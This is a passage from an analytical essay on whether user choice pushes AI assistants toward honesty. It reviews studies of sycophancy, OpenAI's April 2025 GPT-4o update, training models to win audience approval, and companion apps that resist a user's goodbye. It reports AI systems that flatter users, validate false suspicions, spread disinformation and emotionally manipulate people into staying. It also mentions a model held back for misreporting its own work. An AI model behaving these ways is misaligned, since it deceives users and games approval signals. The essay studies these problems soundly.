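Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. A critic could object that this gives providers an excuse to ignore what people ask for. Users usually know their own lives better than a provider does, and they have to live with the results. *SIGMA* (2026) takes this view in a sample specification, a written description of how a model should behave. The specification directs the model to explain risks the person may not have considered and then respect their choice, because withholding help on the assumption that people can't handle it is disrespectful "and usually mistaken". Providers could also claim to be protecting users when they refuse requests that are merely expensive or embarrassing for the provider.

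This objection is much weaker when a choice harms someone else. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and the specification in *SIGMA* excludes help with genuinely harmful conduct. Refusing to help the gambler deceive his wife doesn't interfere with a decision that was his alone.

When only the user is at risk, an assistant can give advice without taking over the decision. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that assistants should be fiduciaries, required to put the user's interests first, as a trustee must. It considers a user who asks for tips on the best vape, which an overly strict fiduciary would refuse to give because vaping is unhealthy. It argues that a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. On this view, an assistant could mention the health risks and still answer the question.

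A stronger reply is that providers can't avoid choosing between standards. Training an assistant to maximize clicks favors a person's impulses over their considered wishes. Providers could instead let users decide in advance. A student could tell an assistant in September to give hints but never finished essays, and the assistant would then enforce the student's own decision, rather than the provider's, even the night before a deadline in December.

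There is still dispute over whether the student's decision in September should count for more than the one in December, since the student may have changed their mind for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for a user's can disempower that user, even with good intentions. There is also no agreement on what an assistant should do for users who never set a rule, such as a grieving person who has stopped mentioning friends. Asking about this once can serve as advice, but it becomes nagging if the assistant does it every night.

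Competition also makes such rules harder to keep. The student's assistant may refuse to write the essay, but the student can switch in a few seconds to a rival that will. The easier it is to leave an assistant, the less useful it is for helping people stick to their own earlier decisions.

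## Sycophancy as a trait that users select

A student who can switch to a more compliant assistant can just as easily switch to a more flattering one. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests do not justify it. It is a hard test of premises 3 and 4 because a sycophantic assistant pleases users by being less honest with them and may leave them worse off.

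In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who were asked about AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that the human preferences used in training can favor answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. Researchers have since had people talk to sycophantic assistants and asked whether they would use those assistants again.

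### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described two experiments on advice. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. The three experiments had 2,405 American participants in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that either supported or criticized them.

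Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in two of the experiments and about 15% higher in the other. Their stated likelihood of using the assistant again was 13% higher. The 13% is a difference in ratings on a 7-point scale, so it doesn't mean 13% more people would have come back.

The sycophantic replies also made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, by 21% to 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The people they had quarreled with were thus less likely to get an apology, but whether the users were worse off depends on the standard used (see "The difference between what choosers prefer and what is good for them").

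The weakness of these experiments is the assistant they compared with the sycophantic one. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. An honest adviser would have told some of these people they were right. The live-chat result therefore shows that people prefer support to blanket condemnation, which is much less surprising than a preference for flattery over honesty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

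The choice of comparison may also have inflated the effect on behavior. In a follow-up with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant were no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that the effect they found came partly from criticism making people more willing to apologize, as well as from flattery making them less willing.

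### Do people knowingly choose flattery?

Someone who says they want the truth but prefers a sycophantic assistant may be putting comfort first, or may have mistaken flattery for an honest opinion. Cheng and colleagues found good evidence of this mistake. Participants trusted the sycophantic assistant's competence and integrity more. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as people who had used the critical version described theirs that way.

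Premise 2 of the market argument fails if people mistake flattery for honesty. Better information might then help, as it did when Erlei showed buyers the AI sellers' goals. But if people recognize flattery and want it anyway, premise 3 fails, and labeling sycophantic assistants would only make them easier to find.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing what people want by giving them a choice. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled assistants. One was sycophantic and supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with about a third expected by chance.

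People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many participants therefore seem to have wanted something other than the best advice, which is reasonable in a conversation about one's own life.

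Even so, 45.4% chose one of the other two. An assistant that didn't flatter people could keep a large group of customers if they could find it. The conversations also had only three exchanges each, so people could notice whether an assistant was pleasant but couldn't find out whether its advice worked.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 people. Some had no assistant, and the rest held 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

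Users of the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the assistant and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, than for users of the neutral assistant.

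People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had no effect. The researchers had also registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They found no significant difference in time spent with other people, in willingness to admit that one might be wrong, or in how well people felt understood by others.

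Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. But users are unlikely to leave an assistant over a drop of 0.19 points in their social satisfaction, because they can't notice a drop that small and trace it to the assistant, while they notice the pleasure of being understood in every conversation. The trial can't show whether participants would have stayed without payment, since the researchers paid them to finish. About 16% of those with an assistant dropped out, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three versions.

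### Does more flattery win more approval?

A simple liking for flattery does not seem to explain which assistants users prefer. In two experiments that used an ordinary assistant for comparison, the most sycophantic assistant was not the most popular.

Naveed and Fain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy first, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. They instructed one sycophantic persona to be mildly agreeable and another to be strongly agreeable, and gave the baseline no special instructions. They first tested the personas using questions from a published truthfulness test and a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas.

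| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Average gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The sycophantic personas gave up correct answers when someone objected, but not because they lacked knowledge. Without any pressure, all the personas did about equally well on general-knowledge questions.

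Another 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the personas and rated it on 5-point scales. The objective persona received the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not significantly improve ratings of respect, satisfaction or trust.

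Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but users in their study didn't choose wrong answers over accurate ones. The raters discussed whether to ban single-use plastics or adopt a four-day week, and never saw the test on which the sycophantic persona got 91% of the answers wrong. The email study doesn't show a hidden harm or benefit either, since the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between the personas, perhaps because an email complaining about the wrong headphones is easy to write.

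A much larger experiment gives stronger support to the finding that added sycophancy wins no extra approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about two-thirds of the decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. Half of these chatbots had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

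That instruction raised the share of arguments on the user's side from 62% to 77%. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, and the researchers honored this choice for a small random group. All three differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly distinguishable from chance. With more than 10,000 conversations, the experiment would very probably have detected any substantial preference for more sycophancy.

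Participants cared more about which model they were using. They were 5.6 points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

The ordinary chatbot also helped people somewhat, even though it was already sycophantic. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up far apart in their decisions. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth, and it made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version left the gap essentially unchanged, so its users lost most of the benefit of a second opinion. They also liked it slightly less, so the more helpful chatbot in this experiment was also the more appealing one, as premise 4 requires.

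### When users notice

Some experiments made the sycophancy obvious. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a custom version designed to agree with their guesses. Everyone had to consult the assistant on the first question but could ignore it on the next two. Of those given standard ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those given the sycophantic version.

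Half of each group also saw the correct answer after every question. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half that saw the answers. The others often had doubts but didn't always act on them. Of the 16 people who relied on the sycophantic version throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 afterwards called it unreliable or inaccurate. Most of the 16 blamed its tendency to agree with them. Crowdworkers paid a flat fee have little reason to look for a better answer, but many ordinary users are also in a hurry.

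The sycophancy in Carro's experiment was extreme, and a subtler version can raise trust instead of lowering it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that began with a balanced view. It then either moved toward the user's opinion or stayed balanced, and it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. Moving toward the user's opinion raised trust when the assistant kept a neutral tone, but when it praised the user, the same shift made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

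Users may not drive out sycophancy even if they learn to spot it. If they penalize assistants more reliably for compliments than for unwarranted agreement, a provider can keep their trust by removing only the compliments. The remaining agreement could do more harm than the compliments, for example when an assistant quietly adopts a user's view of a medical symptom.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, looked for the point at which support becomes excessive. About 1,000 people read critical, neutral, mildly supportive and gushing replies to workplace and personal conflicts. They trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most and rated them most competent, and both ratings fell once the praise became strong. Mildly supportive replies also generally seemed warmest, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where the most extreme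 flattery seemed even warmer.

Yu and Rau also had ten models respond to 20 real conflicts and used language models to grade the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most. Newer models have since appeared, but because models differ in this way, users who switch assistants can also change how much flattery they get.

### Why the experiments disagree

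Much of the disagreement disappears if people like a moderate amount of agreement best. Suppose sycophancy *s* runs from 0, for an assistant that always criticizes, to 10, for one that always agrees, and that an assistant's appeal is −(*s* − 6)². With these invented numbers, four assistants compare as follows:

| Assistant | Sycophancy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | −36 |
| Neutral | 3 | −9 |
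| Ordinary | 6 | 0 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8 | −4 |

Users find a strongly sycophantic assistant more appealing than a critical or neutral one, but less appealing than an ordinary one. Three studies could all have observed this preference, since each compared sycophancy with something different. Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism, Ibrahim and colleagues offered a sycophantic assistant alongside a neutral and a challenging one, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an assistant that behaved much like the products people already use.

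Biologists call this kind of selection stabilizing because it favors a middle value over both extremes. It would stop assistants from becoming ever more flattering, as they would in Fisher's runaway process, but it wouldn't make them honest. If people made their best decisions with an assistant at 3 but preferred one at 6, a provider that moved from 6 to 3 would lose customers.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy users like. They tested 54 other models from eight companies and found that all of them offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. None was as one-sided as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, and one-sidedness has shown no clear trend since 2024. But companies may also limit sycophancy because they fear the kind of bad publicity OpenAI received for its GPT-4o update of April 2025 (see "Optimizing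 assistants for approval and engagement").

How much agreement users want probably depends on the task. A person describing a quarrel with their sister may want sympathy, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot more often in tasks with a correct answer and less often in moral ones. Few of the tasks involved a person's identity or self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices that do.

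Whether users can see errors also matters. Carro's participants lost trust when they saw the right answers, while Naveed and Fain's couldn't catch the assistant in an error because the policy question had no agreed answer. Noticing errors depends on the user as well as the task. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Yu and Rau, citing the same work, add that users didn't always recognize the excessive agreement.

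Longer use might or might not turn users against sycophantic assistants. A person who follows flattering advice for a year may lose a job or a friend and begin to doubt the assistant. But the advice is only one possible cause of the loss, and an assistant that always takes the user's side will readily suggest another. Users showed no sign of tiring of sycophancy in the three-week trial, and no experiment described here lasted longer.

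### Can an assistant be both warm and honest?

People may dislike frank assistants because the assistants disagree with them, or because they disagree coldly. If coldness is the problem, a provider could win customers with an assistant that is kind and still corrects them. Naveed and Fain can't separate these explanations, because their personas differed in tone as well as in agreement. Users found the objective persona less respectful than the others even though it was instructed to be respectful, so a simple instruction isn't enough to fix the tone.

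In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and sycophancy separately by rewriting both the sycophantic and the critical replies in the tone of a close friend. Critical replies changed people's views of the dispute as much in a friendly tone as in an impersonal one. People still preferred sycophantic replies to critical ones when both were friendly. The sycophantic replies' lead in perceived integrity was smaller in that case, although the estimate is very uncertain. The friendly tone made no reliable difference to their lead in perceived quality or in people's intention to return.

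The results are more encouraging where the honest assistant didn't have to condemn anyone. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people trusted a complimentary assistant more if it kept its balanced view than if it adopted theirs. Yu and Rau's participants liked mildly supportive replies, which acknowledged the user's feelings without endorsing everything the user had done. For example, an assistant can tell someone that their anger is understandable and that they owe their sister an apology.

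None of the three assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment was designed to be both warm and frank. The researchers used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. Participants who wanted to feel understood therefore had one obvious option. Some of the 54.6% who chose it might have preferred a sympathetic assistant that told them when they were wrong.

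Such an assistant may be hard to train. The title of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher states that training language models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". A provider that wants both qualities would have to check accuracy as it adds warmth and correct whatever gets worse, and users may never notice or reward this extra work.

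## Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement

Premise 5 is that providers respond to users' choices by improving how their assistants really behave. Providers collect ratings, comparisons and usage records while developing a model, and these affect its behavior much sooner than lost subscriptions would. But an assistant can score well on all these measures without being honest.

### From a thumbs-up to a new model

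OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI first trained a candidate model to imitate good answers from people or other models. The candidate then wrote its own answers, and OpenAI scored them with several "reward signals", which covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules, and whether users liked it. Training made high-scoring answers more likely.

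The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.5 points. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. Under the preference-training formula given earlier, with *β* at 1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up flattering users 38% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

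OpenAI then put the candidate through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by experts. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the candidate while everyone else kept the current model. The company compared the two groups' thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use.

Patterns of use can include retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Retention can shape an assistant even if it plays no part in training. A provider that builds five candidates and releases the one with the highest retention is selecting for whatever made people return, whether that was better answers or habit.

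A/B tests are much better at detecting small changes in popularity than rare harms. Suppose each version has 10,000 rated conversations. A rise in approval from 80% to 82% would stand out. If serious problems doubled from one conversation in 1,000 to two, there would be about 20 bad conversations instead of 10, a difference that could still be due to chance. The provider would also need to be counting those problems to see the difference at all.

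### Leaderboards based on votes

Some votes come from outside the company, through Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. A high rank brings publicity, so providers have a reason to train for these votes.

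In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. Developers couldn't download that version, and the one available to them ranked 32nd when it was later added.

LMArena has also let companies test several versions privately and publish the result of only one. This favors lucky versions as well as good ones. If ten equally good versions each have a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest scorer will on average appear about 15 points better than it is. LMArena can adjust its ratings for length and formatting, which removes part of the reward for long, heavily formatted answers, but it has no similar adjustment for false statements that voters believed.

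### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

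The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

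Users soon complained and shared examples of absurd praise. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI promised in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the longer account, it also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest about its work, is consistent with that promise.

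The episode shows that a provider can follow its users' approval and release a worse assistant. It is weaker evidence that users like flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and people in the A/B test may have liked it for other reasons. OpenAI didn't publish the test results or an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so the signal's role is plausible but unconfirmed.

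### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. About 6% did both. Many people also objected that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

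The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that people objected to these switches as well as to GPT-4o's removal. Part of the problem for these users was that they couldn't be sure of getting the partner they had chosen.

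On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Campaigners replied that ChatGPT kept switching them to newer models and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could select it. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

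OpenAI went ahead with the removal, but the campaign to keep the model continued, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on February 28, and by October 11 a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Some campaigners had come to ask only that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or at least not delete them.

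GPT-4o remained available to developers, but not in the chat version many users remembered. OpenAI withdrew that version from its developer service on February 17 without offering a permanent copy. The oldest fixed version was due to be shut down on October 23, and OpenAI's schedule for developers lists January 14, 2027, as the shutdown date for the other two.

### Which users should a provider listen to?

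The GPT-4o case supports both sides of the argument about user choice. Users objected to excessive flattery in April, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A few months later, many users fought to keep a model that critics considered sycophantic, and OpenAI brought it back.

People could reasonably have disliked both changes. In April they got a new and extreme version of GPT-4o, which lasted only a few days. In August they lost a familiar model and got one that many found cold. Different people may also have protested each time, since someone who found GPT-4o annoying had little reason to campaign when it disappeared.

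VentureBeat describes an argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. Attachment can make people defend something that harms them. In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing a model that manipulated users emotionally during long conversations. But people also campaign for products that are good for them, so the protest alone doesn't show whether the model was harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the reaction as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but not those from people who had built their work around the model.

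In both episodes, users influenced OpenAI mostly by complaining. Lai and Wu both cite the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", meaning leaving, and "voice", meaning trying to change an organization from within. No rival could offer GPT-4o, so protest was a natural response for people attached to it, much as chasing is for a resident fish with only one cleaner.

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company improved the models' personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On January 22, 2026, according to its release notes, it also made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A vocal minority therefore had a clear effect on how the default assistant talked to all users. Still, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer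 model's personality cold.

### Training models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so its experience can't show what training for approval does by itself. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers each picked the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, each with a different life story. The researchers then trained the model on the messages that most readers picked. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers told the models to stay truthful throughout.

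With the second method, the trained models beat their original versions in about 53% of comparisons for sales, 54% for elections and 55% for social media, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Average relative change, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% |
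| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% |

Many of the percentage increases are large because the problems were rare to begin with. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by about 40%, from roughly 9 in 1,024 to 13. The 71% average increase for disinformation in posts combines a near tripling for Qwen with a fall for Llama.

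The abstract makes the trade-off between success and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it come from Qwen. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, so in that case honesty can't have been traded for sales. Training may have changed the model's style in a way that produced more unsupported claims.

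El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers who had an age, sex, education and income but no life story. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 6%. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are therefore more dependable than the other results.

The researchers also asked people to compare product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This confirmed that the training made pitches more persuasive to humans, but it did not test whether training on human choices would produce the same harms. Simulated readers saw only the messages and could not look up a product. Real customers can check a claim, return a product or warn others, which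 the researchers acknowledge could discourage false claims.

Like the simulated readers, users of assistants often can't check much of what they are told. The experiment suggests that training for their approval can make false claims somewhat more common, even when the model is instructed to be truthful. However, the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model, the task and the audience.

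### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially harmful conversations with Claude. Their sample contained more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

They also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values gave one much less often, and many of these conversations included expressions of regret. Users can therefore penalize harm they notice during the conversation, but they give good ratings to harm they mistake for help.

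In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the assistant seldom invented false claims. It more often validated what the user already suspected, such as that strangers were following them. A provider that trained its assistant only against inventing false claims could miss most of these cases.

The ratings can't show that users preferred the harmful answers, because each rating covered a whole conversation and no user saw an alternative. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

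Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred answers that could weaken a user's independence. A provider that chooses a better target than users' approval thus still has to find a measurement that captures it.

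### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies that earn more when people stay longer have a direct reason to optimize for engagement. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. These apps offer artificial friends or romantic partners, and most earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising.

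The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies accused the user of leaving too early, and others claimed that the chatbot would suffer or hinted at a secret it was about to reveal. The sixth app, Flourish, did none of this.

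In a controlled experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered each with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People stayed another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary farewell, compared with 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The other four replies also kept people longer. Curiosity explained much of that line's effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, but a provider that looked only at session length would have counted their longer stays as success.

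User choice may protect people against the cruder tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it:

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 48 |
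| Demand for an answer | 60 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 74 |

The hint that kept people longest did not make them more inclined to quit. If real users behave the same way, a company that tracked both session length and cancellations would drop the pleading and grabbing but keep the hint. Users' choices would then have removed the manipulation they could recognize, but not the most effective kind.

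The intentions were hypothetical, and people who had used an app for months might react differently. De Freitas and colleagues also can't tell from the outside whether the companies trained their chatbots to behave this way. A chatbot could have learned clingy farewells from romantic fiction, and a company could have left them in because they didn't hurt its figures.

### Can providers aim at something else?

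Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it focuses on well-being. It also sold no premium features at the time of the study, so it had less to gain than the other apps from longer sessions.

The large providers say they aim for more than approval and engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people finished what they came to do than about how long they spent in ChatGPT, although it also looked at whether they returned. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid flattery and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude for the reasons they return to a trusted friend. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it promised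 users less flattery and the answers they needed to hear.

There is some evidence that sycophancy has fallen. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had dropped from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own test, which used prompts designed to provoke them. The company also said that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, so it was apparently willing to give up some approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's tests of one-sidedness, by contrast, showed no clear trend. Both results could be correct, because a model can stop giving absurd praise and still offer mostly arguments that favor the user.

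Companies pursuing their stated aims also face pressure from customers. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the company said it also reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Some customers protested, and OpenAI then made its next models warmer. It also let users adjust ChatGPT's tone, which left much of the decision to them. People who want plain answers can therefore avoid a personality that others prefer, and those who want more agreement can move closer to it without changing providers.

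Outsiders can't see how much weight a provider gives to users' ratings, or how often it rejects a model that its users preferred. OpenAI's promise to overrule favorable A/B tests would be easier to judge if the company published the cases where testers and users disagreed, including those where it sided with the users. The public learned about the disagreement over GPT-4o only because the update went wrong.

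## Companies that choose assistants for other people

ChatGPT's users could protest when OpenAI changed a model, and many could cancel a subscription. People who use a bank's chatbot or a tool their employer supplies have no subscription to cancel, because a company chose the model for them.

The company choosing the assistant can be an enterprise buyer, such as a law firm picking a tool for its lawyers, or an operator, such as an online shop that builds a customer service bot on a provider's model and writes the bot's instructions. The lawyers and the shoppers are the users. Premise 6 is that users are the customers whose choices bring in revenue, so it matters how much of the revenue comes from them.

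### Where the revenue comes from

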